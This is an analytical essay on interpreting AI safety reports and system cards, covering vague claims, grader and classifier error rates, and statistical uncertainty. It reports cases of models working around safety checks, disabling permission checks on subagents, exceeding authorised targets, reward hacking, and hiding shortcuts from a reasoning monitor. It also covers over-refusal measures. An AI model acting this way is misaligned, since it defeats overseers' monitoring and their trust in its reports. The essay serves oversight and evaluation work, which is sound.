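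It can also be hard to tell which version of a model a claim concerns. The summary of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, but ten pages later the card describes it as having "no safeguards". The difference matters a good deal for a test of how the product handles harmful requests, though hardly at all for a test of what the model knows. Anthropic also ran some tests on a third, "helpful-only" version from training, so readers need to check which version each result is labeled with.

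The procedure works best for claims about what a model did or can do. It works less well for judgements of probability, such as "somewhat unlikely" in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, because they draw on many findings and can't be traced to a single numerator.

### Biological capability

In its summary, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". Anthropic specifies the kind of person and the kind of weapon, and ties the claim to its lower threshold, CB-1. But "meaningfully" is vague, and could mean that the model saves a novice a week of work or that it turns near-certain failure into likely success.

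The evidence includes the two virology scores that passed Anthropic's mark for a notable result. These scores measure how well the model performs a task, not how much better a person performs with its help. A developer could measure that help directly by giving one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary tools such as web search, then comparing their results. A cautious rewrite would be: "Mythos 5.1 passed our mark on two virology tasks, and from this and other evidence we judge that it could help a person with basic training make a known weapon."

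Anthropic came closer to measuring help in an exercise for Mythos 5.2. According to passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said it would have been impossible to complete the task within 16 hours without the model. In a second scenario, about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Both results give exact counts for a fairly clear question. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for 13 of 16 runs from about 57% to 93%. A bigger limitation is that participants had to judge the model's help themselves by imagining working without it, so the results are better evidence that most of them thought they needed the model than that they actually did.

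Graders also estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison is useful, but the increase could partly reflect more ambitious reports, which take longer to reproduce. Readers would also want to know how many graders there were and how much their estimates differed. In the same part of the card, Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. The examples explain the kind of failure well, but "pervasive" is a claim about frequency, so the most relevant figure would be the number of reports in which graders found such failures.

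Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) begins its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on page 21 and gives its conclusion on page 31. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains that the company's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the point at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". A finding that a model has reached such a level therefore describes the model's ability before Google adds protections. A reader who stops at the conclusion on page 31 will miss the results on how well the safeguards resist chemical and biological misuse, which start on page 61.

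### Observed misbehaviour

Anthropic gives firmer numerical support for its account of how Mythos 5.1 behaved inside the company. Its monitoring caught "rare cases" of the model working around safety checks and "very rare cases" of it launching subagents (which carry out parts of a task for it) with permission checks disabled. Anthropic gives one upper limit for both, 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), so readers can't tell how much rarer the "very rare" cases were.

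Readers also need the total number of completions to know how many incidents the percentage represents. A rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 incidents in a million completions and almost 100,000 in a billion. The unit matters as well, because a model may produce hundreds of completions during one long task. If a task involved 200 completions and incidents occurred at random, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of tasks. The same behaviour could then be described as "one output in 10,000" or as "one task in 50", which sounds much worse.

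The grader in this case is Anthropic's monitoring system. To learn how many incidents it misses, a reader has to check the appendix to the August risk report that describes the system and its evaluation. Until the reader has done so, the verb "caught" should stay in the claim, since the monitoring could have missed other cases.

OpenAI's claim that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, has a clear definition and a strong comparator. Before relying on the size of the gap, a reader should check how many cases the 0% is based on and whether Astra, like Sol, ran without its production safeguards. It also matters when OpenAI wrote the test, because a model trained on similar tasks may have learned to behave well on them but not elsewhere. In its September revision, OpenAI clarified which alignment evaluations it had constructed after training.

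Google's best-supported claim about misbehaviour concerns a mistake in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model had originally taken 1,000 shortcuts, of which it mentioned 888 and left 112 unmentioned. A 61% fall in the mentioned ones would leave 346. If the number of unmentioned ones had stayed at 112, their share would still have risen to about 24% because the total had shrunk. The reported share is well above 24%, so if the figures come from comparable sets of tasks, the model must also have left more shortcuts unmentioned than before. This finding depends on how Google detected shortcuts that the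 model had not mentioned, so the next item to trace is the grader.

Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, and that it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. The denominator for the first claim is the number of tests, and for the second it is the amount of training that Google examined.

### Safeguards

In the 5.1 summary, Anthropic immediately explains the often vague word "mixed" with three findings. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. It gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models, and in longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. The card has a separate results section for each finding.

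The first phrase to trace is "somewhat more often", because the size of a change depends on how it is measured. If earlier models handled 99% of harmful requests properly and the new one handles 98%, the success rate has fallen by one percentage point, but the failure rate has doubled. The result also depends on the product. Anthropic found that the safety instructions it adds on its own website, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. That improvement may not apply to other companies' software built on the model without those instructions.

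Anthropic uses two different measures to compare its cybersecurity classifiers. It says that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, defining a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. It also says that the Fable 5.1 safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A trigger may be a false positive or a correct block, so the second comparison does not establish which model blocks more harmless work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but this figure also combines correct blocks with mistakes.

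In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from real use and human red-teaming. "Significantly" could mean statistically significant or just "a lot". OpenAI then makes a more precise claim, that Astra is a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it does better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. The two measures are responding safely to unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. OpenAI gives no figures for this claim, but anyone with both rates for both models could refute it by showing that Astra did worse on either.

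Outside evaluators also use vague words. SecureBio tested several OpenAI checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development, and found that they "regularly redirected" dual-use queries towards safer responses. Dual-use queries are those whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful ends. "Regularly" could mean 60% of these queries or 99%. SecureBio had not systematically tested whether jailbreaks could defeat the protections, so it was unsure whether the protections would stop a highly motivated user. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts plan remained a critical biosecurity concern. Quoting only the finding about redirected queries would make SecureBio sound far more reassured than it was.

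### Nine claims side by side

The table records what a reader learns from the wording of each claim alone. "Look up" marks an item the reader must find in the surrounding text, a later section or another document. None of the nine claims includes an uncertainty interval in its wording, and only the first is tied to a named threshold.

| Source | Claim | Definition | Numerator and denominator | Grader | Comparator |
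|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help" a person make a known weapon | Covers the person and the weapon, but not the amount of help | Look up | Look up | Look up |
| Mowshowitz, quoting Anthropic | Most participants said a task was impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2 | Clear | 13 of 16 | The participants | Imagined work without the model |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in "rare cases" | Given through examples | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions; look up the total | Internal monitoring | Look up |
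| OpenAI | Astra did not go beyond its authorised target in one test | Clear | 0%; look up the total | Look up | GPT-5.6 Sol, at 48% |
| Dragan and Popa | A penalty led a model to hide a larger share of its shortcuts | Clear | 36.4% of shortcuts; look up the total | Look up | 11.2% without the penalty |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 "rarely" refused harmless requests | Covers the requests, but not "rarely" | Look up | Look up | Look up |
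| OpenAI | Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" | Covers the source of the requests, but not "significantly" | Look up | Look up | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SecureBio | OpenAI checkpoints "regularly redirected" dual-use queries | Covers the behaviour, but not "regularly" | Look up | Look up | Earlier models such as GPT-5.4 |
| Google | There is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research | Covers the scope, but not "significant" | Look up | Look up | Look up |

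These passages illustrate the method and are not a random sample, so the number of gaps in the table can't be used to estimate how often such gaps occur in safety reports. An entry of "look up" is not in itself a criticism, because a summary that included every interval and grader would be unreadable, and the 5.1 card has more than 200 pages where those details can go.

Descriptive words are harder to trace to evidence when a report relies on other documents. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for known limitations, acceptable use, evaluation approach and safety policies. A reader who wants to know what counted as a safety violation for Gemini 3.7 Flash therefore has to consult the 3.6 card and check that its definition still applies. These references save space and are reasonable if nothing has changed.

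In the last claim in the table, "end-to-end" restricts Google's finding to the research process as a whole, so individual steps could become much faster without contradicting it. Google says in a second finding that some components of AI research are getting automated but that humans remain involved. "Significant" leaves open whether Google would count an overall speed-up of 20%. By contrast, Mowshowitz reports that the independent evaluator METR estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. This estimate may be wrong, but it makes clear how large an effect METR means.

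In a summary printed in the card for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) calls the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on strong performance in one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information that Anthropic supplied through a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text. METR's judgement is therefore not fully independent of Anthropic's own account, though this does not make the finding wrong. METR discloses the arrangement at the top of its summary and directs readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

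Even when a developer indicates uncertainty, the reader may not know how to interpret it. In the 5.1 summary, Anthropic says that the model's net accuracy on factual questions is slightly below that of Mythos 5 but "within error bars". Error bars can show one standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, or a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. Suppose two models answer 60% and 65% of 1,000 questions correctly. Bars of one standard error run from 58.5% to 61.5% and from 63.5% to 66.5%, so they don't overlap. The 95% intervals run from 57% to 63% and from 62% to 68%, so they do.

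A chart of the same results could therefore suggest a clear difference or none, depending on what the error bars represent, which the caption may not explain. Checking whether the bars overlap is a poor test of a difference anyway. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the models runs from about 0.8 to 9.2 percentage points, which excludes zero even though the models' separate intervals overlap. A caption should state what the bars represent and how many questions or runs they summarise. A developer who claims a difference should give an interval for that difference.

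Many descriptive claims compare a model only with its predecessors. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found the models communicate more clearly than past Fable and Mythos models. That comparison may be enough for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but it is not enough for a claim about safety. When Anthropic said in July that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties", the claim did not rule out problems that Opus 5 shared with an earlier model.

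Such comparisons also cannot establish a lead over competitors. OpenAI calls Astra the smartest and most aligned model in the world on the Filipino version of its launch page. A large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol cannot support the claim that Astra is the most aligned, which requires results for other companies' models on the same tests.

Several comparisons together can rank models, but they don't show how far apart the models are. In June, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Opus 5 on its automated audit, but ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. If the audit stayed the same over the summer, Opus 5 behaved best, followed by Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5, with Opus 4.8 at about the same level as Mythos 5. A reader still needs the scores to know whether any of these gaps is large,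 and a fixed reference point to know whether the models as a group are getting better or worse. If five successive models each misbehaved 10% more often than the one before, their developer could truthfully describe every step as a slight regression, even though the last model would misbehave about 61% more often than the model that preceded the series.

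## Error rates of graders and classifiers, and the lessons of diagnostic testing

Most behavioural rates in system cards come from an automated grader, so the grader's missed cases and false alarms affect the published figures. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem in screening tests for decades, and developers can use most of their methods.

### Reading a grader as a diagnostic test

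Suppose a grader reads 8,800 conversations, of which 100 are really deceptive, and flags 264 of them, or 3%. These counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 174 | 8,526 | 8,700 |
| Total | 264 | 8,536 | 8,800 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the grader flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 8,526 of 8,700, or 98%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged items that are real cases, here 90 of 264, or 34%. Machine-learning researchers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

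About two thirds of the flags are false alarms, even though the grader correctly clears 98% of honest conversations. Honest conversations outnumber deceptive ones by 87 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more flags than catching 90% of the deceptive ones. If half the conversations were deceptive, 98% of the same grader's flags would be correct. A developer therefore can't expect the predictive value measured on a test set full of bad behaviour to hold in ordinary use.

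Overall accuracy is even less informative. This grader classifies 97.9% of the conversations correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify 98.9% correctly.

### Correcting the flag rate

In practice, the developer sees only the bottom row of the table. Flags come from two sources, real cases that the grader catches and non-cases that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

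Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM graders. The correction works only if the grader does better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. In the example, the true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%.

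The answer depends heavily on specificity. The next table keeps the flag rate at 3% and the sensitivity at 90%.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.2% | 67% |
| 98% | 1.1% | 34% |
| 97% | 0% | 0% |
| 96% | −1.2% | Impossible |

At 97% specificity, false alarms would account for every flag. At 96%, the formula gives a negative rate, so something must be wrong with the inputs. The developer may have measured specificity on harder conversations than the ones in the test, or the mismatch may be due to chance. Errors in sensitivity change the estimate much less here. If sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 1.1% to 1.3%.

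The rarer the behaviour, the higher the specificity has to be. Even a monitor with 99.99% specificity would wrongly flag about 0.01% of harmless completions, which is as high as Anthropic's upper limit for the incidents it caught. Staff can remove the false alarms by checking every flag. Only missed cases then distort the count, so the true rate is the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity.

Correcting for grader error can raise a rate as well as lower it. Lee and colleagues show that a raw rate tends to be too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. False positives and false negatives balance when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), or about 17% for the grader above. If half of all conversations were deceptive, that grader would flag only 46% of conversations.

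Grader errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose the same grader flags 4% of an older model's tasks and 2% of a newer one's. Misbehaviour appears to have halved, but the corrected rates are 2.3% and zero. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. For the same reason, the true improvement could be larger. It could also be smaller, if the grader was worse at recognising Astra's misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

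### Uncertainty about the grader itself

A developer has to estimate a grader's error rates, usually by comparing its answers with human labels on a *calibration set*. Suppose reviewers label 100 conversations as deceptive and 500 as honest, and the grader agrees with them on 90 of the deceptive ones and 490 of the honest ones. If those agreement rates of 90% and 98% were exact, the 95% interval for the true rate of deception would run from about 0.7% to 1.5%. The interval proposed by Lee and colleagues also accounts for sampling error in the calibration set. It runs from 0 to 2.4%, so the developer can no longer rule out that the model never deceives anyone.

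An interval calculated from the raw flags alone would run from about 2.7% to 3.4%. It looks precise but lies entirely above the corrected range.

Grading more conversations would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Labelling 5,000 honest conversations instead of 500 would narrow it to about 0.5% to 1.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of around 10 labels for each kind of case and using the results to decide where further labels would help most. But a grader with 98% specificity has an 82% chance of making no mistakes on 10 honest conversations, so a pilot that small provides little information about a grader this accurate.

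Deceptive conversations are harder to collect. A random sample of 600 from the example would contain about seven, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Developers can instead construct deceptive conversations, for example by instructing a model to lie, but a grader may catch staged lies more easily than unprompted ones.

A developer could report the whole result in three sentences: "The grader flagged 264 of 8,800 conversations. It flagged 90 of 100 conversations that humans had labeled deceptive and 10 of 500 that they had labeled honest. We estimate that 1.1% of conversations were deceptive (95% interval 0 to 2.4%)."

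Developers sometimes report only that a grader agrees well with human reviewers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, argues that high agreement does not justify running statistical tests on raw grader scores. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". For yes-or-no scores and Cohen's kappa, the risk never disappeared entirely.

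A likely reason is that a grader can be very consistent and still have a small bias, such as a preference for longer answers. A new model that writes longer answers then gains a slight advantage on every question, and the low noise makes that advantage look statistically convincing. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a grader with "substantial agreement" produced a false but highly significant result, even though the hypothetical researchers had combined several graders and asked two people to score a random subset.

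Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, in which people label a small sample and the analyst uses the grader's average error on it to adjust the overall result. The accompanying software gives no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type can be biased when the calibration set differs from the test set. If half the calibration conversations are deceptive but only 1% of the test conversations are, the grader's average error on the first set is a poor guide to its average error on the second. Their method avoids this problem by measuring errors on deceptive and honest conversations separately. It still requires the grader to have the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets, which a developer can't assume with a new model.

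### What diagnostic researchers report

Medical researchers have a checklist for studies of this kind, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, or STARD. The 2015 version has 30 items. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for AI, adds or modifies 18 items, including ones on data sets, the AI system under test, and algorithmic bias. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific reporting guidance, which made studies hard to appraise or compare. Evidence for automated graders arguably lacks such guidance now, and is hard to appraise or compare for the same reason.

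Most of the main items translate easily.

| Item | In a diagnostic study | For a grader or safeguard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | How researchers established who had the disease, and why they chose that method | Who labelled the transcripts, by what definition, and how they settled disagreements |
| Selection of cases | Who was eligible, and whether patients were consecutive, random or hand-picked | Whether transcripts came from ordinary use, attacks or staged scenarios |
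| Cut-off | The score that counts as positive, and whether researchers set it in advance | The score that triggers a flag, and whether the developer set it before seeing the results |
| Blinding | Whether those judging one test knew the result of the other | Whether reviewers saw the grader's answer before giving their own |
| Flow of cases | How many patients received each test, usually in a diagram | How many transcripts the developer generated, filtered, graded and reviewed |
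| Unclear results | How researchers handled indeterminate or missing results | What happened to transcripts that the grader could not classify |
| Cross-tabulation | Test results against the reference standard | All four counts, for each behaviour |
| Precision of estimates | Intervals for sensitivity and specificity | The same intervals, carried into the corrected rate |
| AI version and subgroups | The system tested and its performance across groups | The grader's model and prompt, and its errors by language, topic and type of user |

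Changing the cut-off can change a headline figure even if the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic's 43% figure for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 depends on a cut-off of 6 out of 10, and a cut-off of 5 or 7 could have given quite a different percentage. A developer who chooses the cut-off after seeing the scores can also pick, perhaps unintentionally, the one that makes the grader look best.

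How cases moved through grading and review shows whether a developer could have measured missed cases at all. Staff are naturally inclined to review only flagged transcripts, which are fewer and more interesting. In the example, reviewing all 264 flagged transcripts would reveal 90 real deceptions, but none of the 10 that the grader missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would contain only about one of those 10. Reviewers who found exactly one would estimate that the grader had missed about nine in total, but with very wide uncertainty.

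STARD seems to have improved reporting, though slowly. In a 2015 study in the journal *Radiology*, Korevaar and colleagues found that accuracy studies from 2000 included an average of 11.9 of the 25 items in the original 2003 checklist. The average rose to 13.6 for studies from 2004 and 15.3 for studies from 2012, which still left out almost 40% of the items. Other changes at journals over the same period could explain some of the improvement.

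Incomplete reporting may be partly due to researchers not knowing about reporting guidelines. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, note evidence that guidelines can make reporting more complete, especially when researchers know about them. They checked abstracts against a separate STARD checklist because abstracts strongly influence readers. The summary of a system card has a similar role, so a developer that reports a flag rate there should put the corrected estimate beside it.

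Like STREAM, STARD covers the reporting of a study, not its quality. The consensus framework *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* therefore recommends pairing STARD with PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias.

### A safeguard with published error rates

OpenAI's (2026) model card for its child-safety image classifier, published on 16 November, is closer to a diagnostic accuracy study than most safety documents are. The classifier estimates whether a previously unidentified image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting hotline, helped OpenAI train and evaluate it on restricted data from past cases. These data gave OpenAI a far firmer reference standard than exists for a behaviour like deception.

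Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Images flagged by the new classifier were also about twice as likely to show abuse. The second result follows from the first, since finding the same number of real cases with 52% as many flags makes the predictive value 1.9 times as high. The first result also implies that at least close to half of the old tool's flags were false alarms. But neither result determines the new predictive value, which could have risen, for example, from 10% to 19% or from 45% to 87%.

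Early partners reported their own results, but the figures measure different things, so ranking the results by them would be meaningless. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is a predictive value for the classifier's most confident flags only. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that also depends on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a sensitivity for one kind of image.

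The most troubling result is that the main detection signal flagged only about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). It therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as showing Black children and 10% to 16% of those in the other groups, a miss rate two and a half to four times as high. An average across all groups would have hidden this gap. Its exact size is reliable only if each group contained enough images and those images resemble the ones in actual circulation.

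Rodriguez and colleagues give OpenAI credit for disclosing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes. They note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers publish no such cards. Voluntary disclosure thus awkwardly exposes only the company that publishes its error rates to criticism of them. The reviewers were well qualified and included Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2019 paper that proposed model cards. But not all were fully independent, since Camille François works at ROOST, a non-profit that integrated the classifier into its free review software at launch.

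ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes further limits that OpenAI acknowledges in the card. The classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. OpenAI also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. Suppose a classifier has 85% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. On a test set in which half the images are abusive, 99.9% of its flags would be correct. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, only about 8% of its flags would be correct, and the platform would need enough reviewers to handle roughly 12 false alarms for each abusive image flagged.

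How a developer builds a classifier also affects which cases it misses. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* contrasts classifiers trained on real abuse material with systems that combine a nudity detector and an age estimator. The combined systems can miss images where the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. Two products with the same overall sensitivity could therefore miss different kinds of abuse images.

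Other documents make the two kinds of error harder to separate. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers a model that classifies content according to a written policy, reports results as F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A classifier with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. The first misses 40% of harmful content and the second misses 10%, so a platform choosing between them would want to see precision and recall separately.

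OpenAI also says there that it uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content its larger internal classifier should assess. This kind of chain reduces false alarms but can miss more real cases. If two classifiers each had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity and made errors independently, the chain would catch 81% of real cases and wrongly flag only 0.04% of harmless ones. Both effects would be smaller if the classifiers tended to make the same errors. A developer should therefore report error rates for the whole chain, because the final classifier's error rates leave out content that never reached it.

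### When there is no agreed right answer

The comparison with medicine is weakest at the reference standard. A biopsy can often settle whether a patient has cancer, but no comparable test exists for deception. Reviewers have to apply a definition, and reasonable people may disagree about whether a misleading omission counts. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and assume that reviewers either agree or have a rule for settling disputes. That simplification is sensible in a statistics paper, but in a system card the corrected "true rate" is the rate at which these reviewers, using this definition, would have flagged the conversations.

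Human reviewers can also be less accurate than the grader. Suppose 100 of 8,800 conversations are deceptive and a grader flags exactly those 100, but reviewers recognise only 80 of them. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the grader appears to raise 20 false alarms, and a developer who corrected for these would report 80 deceptive conversations instead of 100. Such mistakes by reviewers may become more common as models write code and scientific arguments that few people can check.

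Some developers use another model as the reference standard. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports how many policy-violating images the company's safeguards catch. It counts an image as violating if an automated grader labels it that way by consensus over 10 judgements. Repeating the judgement removes some random errors, but a grader that consistently misses one kind of violating image will miss it all 10 times.

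Those blind spots can make a safeguard look better than it is. If the grader recognises 80 of 100 violating images, and the safeguards catch 76 of those 80 but only 4 of the other 20, the measured sensitivity is 95% while the true figure is 80%. The risk of this is greatest when the grader and safeguard share training data or come from the same family of models. People could test for it by labelling a random sample of the images the grader judged harmless. OpenAI separates the images caught by checking the user's prompt from those caught by checking the finished image, which helps show what each layer contributes.

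For contested behaviours, a developer can publish the definition with borderline examples, report how often reviewers disagreed, and calculate the result with and without the disputed cases. If reviewers agree that 60 of 8,800 conversations are deceptive and split on another 50, a range of 60 to 110 is a more honest starting point than a single figure.

### A monitor that lost sensitivity

Unlike a tumour, which does not learn to avoid a scan, a model can change during training in ways that make a monitor less effective. One example is Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning, which Dragan and Popa described in October 2026. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller account from Google's safety report, which clarifies what the figures measured.

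Words related to reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent. This figure doesn't count the shortcuts that the model mentioned, so the earlier calculation from 1,000 shortcuts needs replacing. Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts taken silently rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

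If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have changed as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 | Up 26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | Down 10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | About four times as many |

Anyone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, or a large one if they counted words, while the behaviour was getting worse. Such a monitor can catch only the shortcuts the model mentions, so its maximum sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. The correction formula would not have fixed the undercount, because dividing the 801 mentioned shortcuts by the original sensitivity of 88.8% gives an estimate of 902, far below the actual 1,260.

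Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Gemini 4 Argon or to other developers' models. The causal evidence is stronger than a single run would provide, because the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process.

Google could detect the problem because it also had evidence from the solutions themselves, which did not depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Checking the solutions would still miss shortcuts that left no recognisable trace in them. A developer that reports fewer flags on a new model than on the previous one can check the result by measuring the grader's sensitivity again on the new model, using known cases held out of training. If sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 45%, confirmed cases would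 halve even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

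## Sample sizes, uncertainty intervals and results of zero

Even with perfect grading, a measured rate would be somewhat uncertain, because a developer can test only a limited number of tasks, a limited number of times, with particular prompts and tools. A reported interval usually accounts for only part of this variation, so readers need to know which part.

### What an interval covers

Suppose two models each pass 70 of 100 tasks. Model A always passes the same 70 and fails the same 30. Model B has a 70% chance of passing any task on any attempt. The table shows the standard error of each model's score in percentage points.

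| What the developer does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same 100 tasks | 0 | 4.6 |
| Picks 100 new tasks and runs each once | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Picks 100 new tasks and runs each five times | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Repeating each task makes Model B's score more precise but not Model A's, which depends entirely on which tasks the developer picked. Most models fall between the two. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

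Repeated runs also show whether a model always fails on the same tasks or fails on different tasks from run to run, which a single run can't show. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, in which the researchers ran each task five times. They point out that a developer can target a fix at consistent failures, but not at failures that change between runs.

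Neither kind of sampling covers the choice of prompts and tools. In Singh's experiment, changing the answer filter more than doubled a model's score without altering its output, so no interval calculated from that output would have revealed the problem. A developer can repeat the test under several reasonable set-ups and report the range of scores. For a dangerous capability, the highest score matters most, but the developer should confirm it with a fresh run because the best of many attempts is partly luck.

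### NIST's guidance on fixed tests and wider claims

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two documents on these questions. One of them, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), distinguishes two things a score can measure. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included. Model A's benchmark accuracy is 70% with no uncertainty, but the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy runs from about 60% to 78%.

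Safety claims nearly always concern the wider set of possible questions. A model's refusal of the 500 harmful prompts on a developer's list matters to most readers only as evidence that it would refuse others like them. According to NIST's summary, the usual interval, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, is valid for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider set) but too wide for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the test's own questions). Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular test even though the evidence doesn't establish a difference on similar questions.

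Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, reasoning and knowledge in several languages. They analysed the results with *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, then use both to predict the chance of a correct answer. The estimated accuracies were close to simple averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions about the questions, and an analyst can check only some of these assumptions.

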